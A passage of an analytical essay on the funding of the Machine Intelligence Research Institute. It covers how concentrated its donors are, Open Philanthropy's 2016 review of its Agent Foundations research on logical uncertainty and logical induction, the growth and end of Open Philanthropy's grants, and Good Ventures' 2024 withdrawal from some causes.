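3. Each funder rates the recommenders in the same way, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software combines the two sets of figures by simulating many ways in which the funders could divide their money among the recommenders.
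5. The funders settle the amounts. In one earlier round, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, they could make final adjustments of their own.

The value of a further dollar determines the size of a grant. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10 and the first dollar to group B at 5, and thinks both values fall steadily to zero at $100,000. If the recommender has $50,000 to allot, all of it goes to A, because each further dollar to A is worth more than 5 until A has received $50,000. If the recommender has $80,000, A gets $60,000 and B gets $20,000, because the next dollar to either is then worth 4.

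This method helps a group that divides opinion, because one enthusiastic recommender can win it a grant even if the others see little value in its work. That would be unlikely under a majority vote. The method helps a group with large savings less, because an extra dollar may do little good there, however much the recommenders admire the group.

Awards to MIRI itself have been irregular. The figures from 2021 onward come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants database, and the 2020 figures come from Timelines.

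| Year | Awarded to MIRI | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $883,000 | $823,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from McCaleb, $20,000 from SFF |
| 2021–2023 | None | |
| 2024 | $54,000 | From Tallinn |
| 2025 | $1,607,000 | Matching grant from Tallinn |
| 2026 | None | |

These awards total $2,544,000, about $828,000 less than SFF's total on MIRI's list. The table leaves out grants for projects that MIRI hosts, such as AI Impacts, but MIRI may have counted them. In 2026, for example, SFF directed $851,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program.

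The years without an award may not reflect disapproval. MIRI had ample savings after the gifts of 2021 and was not running fundraisers, so it may not have applied, and a recommender who liked its work could reasonably have directed money elsewhere. Disapproval is a less likely explanation for the small award of 2024, because two of the six recommenders who made their names public had previously donated to MIRI. Scott Alexander, the pen name of the blogger Scott Siskind, had given $45,500, and Zvi Mowshowitz had given $25,010.

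### How concentrated the giving is

MIRI has had 4,813 contributors. Its list includes about 180 of them, who gave a total of $39.8 million. With at least $17.1 million from the anonymous cryptocurrency investor, the total is at least $56.9 million, divided as follows.

| Source | Amount ($ millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous investor | 17.1 | 30% |
| Open Philanthropy | 15.9 | 28% |
| Tallinn, SFF and the Berkeley initiative | 6.1 | 11% |
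| Vitalik Buterin | 5.4 | 10% |
| Everyone else on the list | 12.4 | 22% |

Four sources account for 78% of the money. A common measure of concentration squares each donor's share and adds up the results. For MIRI the total is about 0.19, which means its funding was about as concentrated as if five donors had each given the same amount (0.20).

The list is incomplete, but the four sources gave about 70% of MIRI's recorded contributions from 2010 to 2025, which total $63.9 million.

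MIRI's fundraisers were volatile for the same reason. The main ones drew 263 donors in 2015, 251 in 2016, more than 300 in 2017, 348 in 2018 and about 260 in 2019. The highest count was only 39% above the lowest, but the money raised ranged from $589,248 to $2.5 million. The small donors were fairly constant, and a few rich ones decided whether a year was good or bad. A change in MIRI's income can therefore reflect one person's views or fortune, and is weak evidence about donors in general.

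### Did these donors already agree with MIRI?

In a conversation with Karnofsky in May 2011, Tallinn said that the institute was the first group to bring AI safety to his attention, and that this was by far its most important contribution. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited version. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). That could mean as little as 10%, so he may have been well below the pessimists' threshold of 50%.

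A warning from the institute had helped win over Jaan Tallinn, one of its most important donors, which is some support for the idea that alarming warnings bring in donations. But when Karnofsky asked him whether the institute should raise awareness or develop tools to make AI safer, Tallinn said tools were clearly more valuable, comparing the situation to having a terminal disease and looking for a cure. He also admitted that he knew little about the institute's research, and said it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing.

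Many other donors came from the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Several of the larger ones first heard of MIRI through his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began publishing in 2010. Some donors worked for MIRI or helped run it. Blake Borgeson, a board member, has given $510,492, the former researcher Patrick LaVictoire gave $117,199, and Soares gave $33,230. These people knew MIRI's arguments well and had mostly accepted them, so MIRI hardly needed louder warnings to win their support.

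Thiel is the clearest case of a donor who may never have shared the institute's view. After watching him speak at the Singularity Summit, Karnofsky thought Thiel disagreed with that view, because he seemed to want faster innovation. Karnofsky guessed that Thiel gave because of the Summit or a general interest in ambitious technology. The Summit cannot be the whole explanation, because Thiel kept supporting the institute for more than two years after it sold the Summit.

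Thiel's reasons for stopping in 2015 are unclear. He stopped giving about seven years before MIRI began warning the public, so its campaign for a halt did not lose it his money. He has since become openly hostile. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, according to press reports based on recordings, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky as an example.

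## What did Open Philanthropy's 2016 review find, and why did it give money anyway?

In 2012, Karnofsky advised donors to put money in a donor-advised fund rather than give it to MIRI. Four years later, as Open Philanthropy's executive director, he helped decide to give MIRI $500,000. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the award as general support and dates it to August 2016. It was the largest grant MIRI had received and its second-largest single contribution, according to MIRI (2016). Open Philanthropy made the grant even though it had just finished a long review of MIRI's research that left it with "strong reservations" about the work.

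Karnofsky had changed his mind mostly about the danger, and about who counted as an expert on it. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers had good answers to MIRI's worries but weren't bothering to give them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met many people in the field and found that most weren't interested in the subject but had no concrete reason to dismiss it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI, and Karnofsky was surprised by how warmly it was received. He concluded in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and said he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described going from a skeptic of funding such work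 to an advocate.

But if no field had the right experts, it was hard to say who could judge MIRI's research.

### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, because a large grant would pay for more hires and Open Philanthropy wanted to know what such people would produce. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its reviewers, might have helped to write.

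Two groups then read the papers. The first was Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors, all young machine learning researchers: Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who were at universities, Christopher Olah, at Google Brain, and Dario Amodei, at OpenAI. The second was seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous.

The two groups answered different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email in which the lead investigator, Nick Beckstead, described each group's questions. He wanted the outsiders to judge whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. He asked the advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's own program, and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

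Two advisors read each of the four written papers. The fifth item was an unpublished result on "logical induction", which MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential, so no outsider saw it. Instead, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, heard it in person and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research program and why it might matter for safety. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a full day to compare impressions.

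The choice of papers may have hurt MIRI. Soares had also suggested a paper on how players in a game can learn to predict one another, and he thought it had a better than 40% chance of impressing outsiders, higher than for any of the five papers the reviewers read. It was left out, possibly because it drew on earlier work that Christiano had co-written.

### What the papers were trying to do

Four of the five items concerned *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about an answer that a reasoner has enough information to work out but not enough time. Ordinary probability theory can handle missing information, such as the value of a face-down card, but it handles this case badly. For example, nobody has computed the digit of pi at position 10^100, so a sensible person would give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. But the definition of pi already determines the digit, and the standard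 rules require probability 1 for any statement that follows from what one knows and 0 for any statement that contradicts it. An advanced AI would face this problem constantly, for instance when guessing what another program will do without running it.

"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, describes an algorithm that revises its probabilities the longer it runs. P(n, A) is the probability it assigns to statement A at stage n. As n grows, P(n, A) approaches a limit, and these limits obey the usual rules of probability. For example, if A and B cannot both be true, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B. If each statement in an endless list A₁, A₂, A₃, … implies the next, P(n, Aₙ) must also approach a limit, even though the statement changes at every stage.

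"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about learning from patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of pi should think a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3, even without a proof. Harder calculations take longer, so the answers a reasoner learns from arrive later and later. If the answer to question n arrives about eⁿ steps late, a reasoner will have seen only about 14 answers after a million steps. Under such delays, no method can always keep up with the best of a set of rival predictors. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for its algorithm. If one of the predictors is the best possible given what anyone could know at the time, the algorithm's predictions eventually become as good.

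MIRI cared more about the conflict between the two results than about either one. The simplest way to respect logical relationships conflicted with the simplest way to learn patterns, and trying to reconcile them led MIRI's researchers to logical induction. In the remaining paper on this subject, an unfinished draft, Vadim Kosoy asked what makes an estimate good when the exact answer takes too much computation to find.

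The fifth item concerned *reflective reasoning*. A program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must apply the same test to its own successor, so the program has to reason about the reliability of proofs like its own. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, which makes it hard for a program to prove that a successor as powerful as itself is safe.

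Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got around this with a series of assumptions, each asserting that one more enormous infinite set exists. If a statement is provable by assuming n such sets, a system that assumes n + 1 of them can conclude that the statement is true. Each version of the program can therefore trust a successor that assumes one fewer set, and the programmer can make the chain of successors any finite length. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the idea in HOL, a logic that existing proof-checking software uses.

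### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its Agent Foundations program, and that the program had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research it might fund. It held the second view tentatively, since some advisors thought a version of the program could be very valuable if done well.

The advisors agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if *transformative AI* arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

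Both groups found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy's summary of the advisors' discussion compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The comparison was harsh, since MIRI was then spending roughly $2.5 million every 18 months. It was also a little unfair as a measure of productivity, because the five items were only a sample of MIRI's work, weighted toward newer staff.

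Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisors. The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar received the best reviews. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone, though the paper had no worked example of a self-updating program. One advisor thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research. That advisor expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, in which case the problem the paper addressed would never come up.

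"Inductive Coherence" got less favorable reviews. One outside reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If stage n took 2^(2ⁿ) steps, the tenth stage would take about 10^308. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could tell, at any given stage, how close an estimate was to its final value. An advisor objected that the paper was about how strong a reasoner eventually becomes, and that this had little to do with safety. A system could miss a pattern and still be harmless if it recognized its uncertainty, and a system that met the paper's standard could still be certain of something false when it acted.

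The paper on delayed feedback got the worst reviews. One outside reviewer found gaps in its main proof and thought it was close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power, since the question arose from a shortage of it. That reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and another thought any competent graduate student could derive them "in a day or two".

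### What MIRI predicted, and how it replied

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. The table gives Soares's odds for how the outside reviewers would rate each paper, with the result in the last column.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unexciting |
| Delayed feedback | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little new, gaps in the proof |
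| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Reflection in HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |

Soares correctly predicted the papers' general reception but was wrong about which one the reviewers would like. He had given the HOL paper a lower chance of a good rating than two of the others. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the bad reviews were weak evidence. For example, if reviewers would dislike the papers 95% of the time without progress and 80% of the time with it, someone who thought progress was 50% likely should lower that only to 46% after reading the reviews. The warning was also awkward for MIRI, since a donor can't do much with research whose value no outsider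 can detect. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

Yudkowsky argued that good work might look easy because he expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores. A reviewer would think they could have found these ideas themselves. He thought a difficult proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused. This is plausible and fits many good ideas in science, but trivial results also look easy.

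Soares conceded much of the criticism after the reviews. MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable, but was hopeful about logical induction. Soares agreed with nearly all of the review that had estimated a day or two of a graduate student's time. He accepted that the proof lacked rigor, and Taylor supplied the missing steps. He disagreed with the criticism about computing power. Existing theories of ideal reasoning describe methods that no computer could ever carry out, so he counted even a doubly exponential method as progress.

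Soares said that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. Both he and the advisors expected that the builders of the first smarter-than-human AI would not, by default, understand its reasoning well. He thought the real disagreement was that he expected making such an AI safe without that understanding to be much harder than the advisors supposed, and believed that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first.

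MIRI's case for the research therefore depended partly on its pessimism. A small chance of giving the field a better-understood kind of AI is worth much more if the ordinary kind is nearly sure to end in disaster than if engineers can probably make it safe. The advisors' low opinion of the program's relevance was a judgment about the quality of the research, but it rested partly on their view that the risk was lower than MIRI believed.

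### Why $500,000

MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year, and it had around $2.5 million in reserve. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. The most generous option Open Philanthropy considered was $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected that option mainly because it had doubts about Agent Foundations.

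Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose the amount they felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", which was that MIRI had substantial value but should not have all its needs met. The sum was close to what they expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field, though not the very strongest. They added that MIRI's research alone did not justify this comparison, but that its research and other contributions together did.

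Open Philanthropy published its reasoning at length because it expected other donors to want a frank assessment. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) recalls staff's worry that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended, particularly as they had made few grants in the area. MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser brought in less than any of its other main fundraisers from 2015 to 2019. Some donors may have been persuaded by the criticism, while others may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would now support MIRI.

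### The reasons for giving

Open Philanthropy doubted its verdict because MIRI had spent years on a problem almost nobody else worked on, and few people were clearly qualified to assess the result. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest of the four advisors, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If he was right, a grant could do a great deal of good, especially since traditional funders were unlikely to support such unusual research.

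Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI because it expected the organization to bring more careful people into AI safety without drawing them away from the leading AI laboratories, where it guessed they would do more good. It valued MIRI's unusually high estimate of the probability of catastrophic accidents and MIRI's pessimism about finding general safety measures, because Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from some people who concentrated on how the standard approaches could go wrong.

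This is the clearest case of pessimism counting in MIRI's favor, and it supports the idea that funders reward alarm only in a limited way. Open Philanthropy was paying for a variety of views, so its argument for the grant depended on MIRI's view being rare, and could equally justify a grant to an unusually optimistic group.

Open Philanthropy also thought the research might improve. MIRI had done technical research full time only since 2013, and most of its researchers were recent hires. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second program that was closer to ordinary machine learning, but it had produced too little to review.

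The advisors and decision-makers also broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of its having written in depth about the problem of aligning AI with human values since at least 2001. This was close to rewarding MIRI for raising an alarm fifteen years earlier, although they praised its early and detailed explanation of the problem and did not mention how likely MIRI had said disaster was.

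Open Philanthropy also had several smaller reasons to fund MIRI. MIRI had inspired or helped other researchers, and had given early support to two organizations that Open Philanthropy also funded. It shared Open Philanthropy's commitment to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. It was ready to spend the money at once, when few organizations worked on AI risk full time. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it fair to pay for that time and expected to ask for more of it.

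### The reservations

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was about MIRI's research, which was its core work. Despite a great deal of effort, no one at Open Philanthropy had become convinced of the research's value. It also lacked confidence in MIRI's new machine learning program, where MIRI would have less of an advantage over other researchers. MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia, and only one of its staff, Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning.

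Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's pessimism as a way of thinking, but it was also concerned about how MIRI had spread its ideas. It thought MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made many mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It believed others avoided safety research for fear that colleagues would associate them with MIRI. It also mentioned instances of unprofessional behavior, and saw the potential for more harm of this kind.

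The grant's terms reflected these doubts. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but planned a deeper reassessment after two. To continue funding after that, it would probably need a clearer case that the research was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning program, or some other new benefit. But it sharply increased its support the following year.

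### How the review looks ten years later

The advisors' warning about deep learning has held up well. All of today's most capable AI systems were built with deep learning, and Agent Foundations has played no visible part in making them safe. The review form also included a question about what would make each paper relevant or irrelevant. In the published reviews, one advisor answered that the HOL paper would probably be irrelevant if developers had to train systems to reason well and then learn from experience how reliable they were, which fairly describes how AI companies now work.

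The advisor who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" thought the paper might matter if AI turned out radically different from what was then suggested by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Today's systems are still trained networks, no closer to the principled reasoners that MIRI had in mind, although they first learn from huge amounts of text, which few people expected in 2016. The advisor also thought the paper might matter if progress were so fast that any advance thinking would be precious, which is still possible.

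None of this refutes Soares, who had not counted on AI being logic-based. He had hoped basic research would steer the field toward designs that people could understand, and it did not. His other belief, that AI without such understanding would be extremely hard to make safe, is still disputed. If he was right, the advisors correctly predicted that MIRI's program would not help, but the research they preferred may not be enough either.

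Hindsight also makes the grant look more generous than it did in 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. MIRI's research looked least useful if AI arrived that soon. If the chance was near 10%, that was unlikely, and a modest grant made sense. It now looks much more likely, so the same grant would be harder to defend.

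The advisors were evidently good judges of where AI was heading, though partly because they helped to take it there. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic, which Amodei runs and where Olah leads research on what happens inside neural networks. Christiano went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But all four advisors also had a stake in a rival approach, having just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research program based on machine learning. MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work of that kind. Karnofsky called Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt close friends, and acknowledged that the advisors were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers.

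Most of the outside reviewers were also unimpressed, which somewhat weakens the suspicion of bias. But Beckstead had asked them about the quality of the papers, not whether the work would make AI safer. The judgment that has held up best is that Agent Foundations would be of little use if deep learning succeeded quickly, and it came from the people with the most to gain from deep learning's success.

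The review was weakest on logical induction, the result MIRI was most confident in. Only Christiano and Dewey had assessed that result when Open Philanthropy settled on a $500,000 grant, and MIRI had not yet released the paper.

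## Why did Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grow until 2020 and then end?

Open Philanthropy's reviewers were mostly unimpressed by MIRI's research in 2016. Open Philanthropy still recommended another $14.3 million for MIRI over the next four years, but recommended no more general support after that. The grants grew while MIRI was mainly a research group, and the last one ran out before MIRI turned to warning the public in 2023. That campaign is therefore unlikely to explain either the growth or the first missed renewal.

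| Awarded | Amount | Purpose | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support | MIRI's wider contributions, despite doubts about its research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | General support | One expert's high praise for a new result |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Retraining programmers | Help for people moving into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | General support | A committee's averaged votes |
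| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | General support | A committee's averaged votes |

The five grants total $14,756,250, and the last one makes up just over half of that.

### One reviewer's praise

Open Philanthropy made its first large increase sooner than it had planned, after a single enthusiastic review of "logical induction", the result MIRI had been most confident about in 2016. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, whom at least one of its close advisors rated as outstanding, and who had the same reputation in the wider field. It had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

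Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats a probability as a market price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Suppose a reasoner prices "this digit of pi is a 5" at 30 cents for each of a long series of distant digits. About a tenth of the digits are 5s, so a trader who sells a share each time receives 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, and the profits grow without limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits this way while risking only a limited loss. Its price for the digits must therefore settle near 10 cents. The same standard also forces prices toward logical consistency. If shares in a statement and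 in its opposite together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of gaining 10 cents.

MIRI's researchers found an algorithm that meets the standard. It simulates a growing number of traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades cannot exploit it. This one rule achieved both consistency with logic and the ability to learn patterns, which had conflicted in their earlier papers. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the guarantee puts no useful limit on how many mistakes it makes before its prices settle.

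Open Philanthropy called the review a significant update but said it would not generally give a lab this much on such a basis alone. Most of its technical advisors' opinions still left it skeptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it now saw a stronger case for the narrower claim that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a body of research is good, since a funder who asks enough experts will probably find one who likes almost anything. It is better evidence for Open Philanthropy's claim that MIRI's research had a small chance of a large success, because someone making that kind of bet can learn more from one well-qualified admirer than from several lukewarm reviewers. The bet also depended on the rest of the 2016 case for funding MIRI, including its early work on the problem and its unusual outlook.

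Open Philanthropy's other reason was that it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. Neither of the new reasons concerned how likely MIRI thought disaster was.

The much smaller retraining grant, of $150,000, was for programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI would use it for stipends and guidance so that these people could leave their jobs and study full time for three to six months.

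### Averaging the committee's votes

For 2019 and 2020, a new committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors decided the size of the grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members read material from each organization and met to discuss it, including how much more money each group could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees, and could choose to save some of it for later. Each organization's grant was the average of the amounts the members voted to give it.

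Suppose five members had $20 million to allot and voted to give one group $0, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $14 million. It would get the average, $4 million, although a majority would have backed no more than $2 million. Averaging has the same effect as giving each member a fifth of the budget to divide alone. A skeptic can withhold their own fifth but cannot veto the grant, and one strong supporter can make it large. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment.

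Open Philanthropy also admitted that it had struggled to decide how much to give its largest grantees in the effective altruism community and to oversee them adequately. It thought that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it investigated grantees. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy was giving millions may have been relying on less scrutiny than the size of the grants suggested.

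The committee set the size of the grants that make up 70% of the money in the table, and outsiders know very little about why it chose those amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) says only that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy repeated that explanation almost word for word for the 2020 grant, which was nearly three times as large. Neither statement reveals how much the committee members disagreed, or whether any of them voted for MIRI because of its pessimism.

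MIRI's growth is a simpler explanation for most of the increase. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its grant that year provided $1.25 million a year, but MIRI's spending rose so quickly that this covered only 34% of the total in 2018. The 2019 grant brought the share back up to roughly 43%.

MIRI was also due about $1.06 million in 2020 from the second half of the 2019 grant. (Half of that grant's final value would have been $1.33 million, so the committee had probably first chosen about $2.1 million, and Open Philanthropy added the rest that November.) With the new grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, about 60% of its predicted budgets. MIRI spent $7.72 million in 2020, so the 2017 aim of funding half its budget would have meant giving $3.86 million that year. Keeping to that aim would have produced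 more than four-fifths of the increase from $1.25 million to $4.38 million.

The grants also affected MIRI's size, since MIRI could hire more people because it expected the money. But the grants did not grow in response to stronger warnings from MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the most money when it was publishing less, after it announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

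### Ben Delo's missing share

When MIRI announced the 2020 grant, it credited $1.46 million of the money to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019) had announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo would provide money for Open Philanthropy to distribute, starting at around $5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy later added a correction to Karnofsky's post, saying that it had dropped the plan after legal charges against Delo and had never received any money from him. It had already told a few grantees that he was paying for part of their grants, but Moskovitz and Tuna paid for those grants in full. MIRI corrected its announcement too, though it mentioned only "other funders". The size of its grant did not change. The $1.46 million should not be counted as cryptocurrency money, because it came from a Facebook fortune.

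### Did the money really stop?

MIRI's list of contributors seems to show that Open Philanthropy made further contributions after 2020. In a version dated November 13, 2021, Open Philanthropy's total is only $1,800 more than the sum of the five grants in the table, but by April 30, 2026, MIRI had added another $1,167,093.

The extra money was most likely for AI Impacts, the small research group that receives its grants through MIRI. The database kept by Open Philanthropy includes five grants for AI Impacts' general support:

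$32,000 + $100,000 + $50,000 + $364,893 + $620,000 = $1,166,893.

That is $200 less than the increase on MIRI's list. Including the database's sixth grant, $345,000 for a survey of AI experts, would break the match. The match could be luck, since six grants can be combined in 63 ways, but the chance that any combination would fall within $200 of an unrelated number is under 2%. The matching combination is also a natural one, since it contains all the general support and nothing else.

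MIRI's accounts for 2023 support this explanation. The new grants MIRI recorded for AI Impacts that year were large enough to include the $620,000 awarded in August 2023, but not the $345,000 for the survey as well.

MIRI has not explained the change. Awkwardly, Open Philanthropy made the three oldest grants before November 2021, so MIRI must have left them off its earlier list and added them later. If the explanation is right, Open Philanthropy gave nothing more for MIRI's own work after 2020. But for at least three more years it kept supporting a project that MIRI hosted, so it had not cut ties altogether.

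### What MIRI has said about the end

Neither organization appears to have said publicly why no further general support followed. MIRI (2024) came closest to explaining it at the end of 2024, when it told supporters that it had not needed to raise more money for some time because it had received the major gifts of 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. It still expected to finish that year with about $16 million, enough for just over two years.

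MIRI's savings were even larger when the 2020 grant ran out. It ended 2021 with net assets of $29.6 million, more than four years of spending at that year's rate. About $13.6 million of this was still restricted under the anonymous cryptocurrency investor's terms, but the rest would have covered more than the two years of spending that MIRI aimed to hold. Open Philanthropy's committee had considered how much more money each group could use, and on that measure MIRI had a weak claim to more funding in early 2022. Even a funder who admired its work could reasonably have preferred a group that was short of money.

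MIRI's ample savings explain the first few years after the grants ended well, but not the later ones. By late 2025, its reserves were below its two-year target and it was publicly asking for money. Individual donors to the December fundraiser gave all but about $0.5 million of the contributions MIRI recorded that year, so Open Philanthropy cannot have made a grant close to the size of its earlier ones.

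In the 2024 update, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy work. It did not name Open Philanthropy or report that any funder had refused.

### Other possible reasons

Open Philanthropy may also have stopped because the research it had been funding had failed. MIRI began to scale back its alignment program in late 2020, months after receiving its largest grant. Commenting on the appeal that MIRI (2025) posted, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. He considered the earlier Agent Foundations work a clear success.

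The failure would have given Open Philanthropy a good reason to stop funding MIRI even if MIRI's savings had been small. Its 2017 grant was mostly for the salaries of researchers, engineers and support staff, and by 2022 MIRI was no longer planning research on the same scale. There is no public evidence, though, that Open Philanthropy stopped for this reason.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation on its own, because Open Philanthropy made its two committee grants after MIRI had started keeping its research private. But it may have mattered indirectly. An expert's enthusiasm for a particular result had led to the 2017 increase, and another outsider was less likely to become as enthusiastic about work that MIRI kept private. Sabien also wrote that MIRI does not try to justify each of its projects in detail, because it wants the freedom to attempt unusual things that will probably fail.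 He accepted that donors who want a specific, known product should give it less.

In February 2022, Open Philanthropy also discontinued the committee that had twice approved large sums for MIRI. The two years of the last grant had just ended, so a renewal was due at about that time. Open Philanthropy gave the committee's work to two of its program teams, which might have judged MIRI differently or might never have been asked to judge it.

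MIRI's turn to public warning could only have become an obstacle to funding later. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until 2015, was by then in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance and policy. In late 2024 he wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's money for AI risk had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge, rather than to advocating particular measures, because so much about the risk was uncertain. MIRI now had little doubt about the risk and was advocating a halt. Muehlhauser did not mention MIRI, but it would have been a poor candidate for support under that approach. So would a calm group that campaigned for a single policy, so this is not good evidence that Open Philanthropy was punishing alarm.

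### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Some people in the field instead think Moskovitz no longer wanted his name attached to controversial groups. The argument became public in June 2024, when *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger 2024) reported that the foundation would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and did not plan to enter new ones in the near term. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologized to the affected grantees, whom his organization had already told, and warned that staff would now face a higher bar when recommending grants that could take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention.

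Good Ventures did not publish a full list of the areas it was leaving. Berger said it would not take up research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, and people working in the affected areas said it was leaving wild animal and invertebrate welfare. Others said the foundation was also withdrawing from the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong in which MIRI has its roots. The announcement did not mention MIRI.

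Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that he and his colleagues had come to treat money as almost unlimited and had wrongly assumed that everything else was unlimited too. (He later deleted his account, so the forum now shows his comments as anonymous.) He said each unusual cause also took some of his energy, especially if he was not convinced of its value. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being persuaded that it should take priority over the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He had deferred to others about such causes "until it became too much". He also believed that the widening range of causes was making the movement less attractive to other funders. He expected to keep funding many unusual things, and thought AI safety deserved more of his attention.

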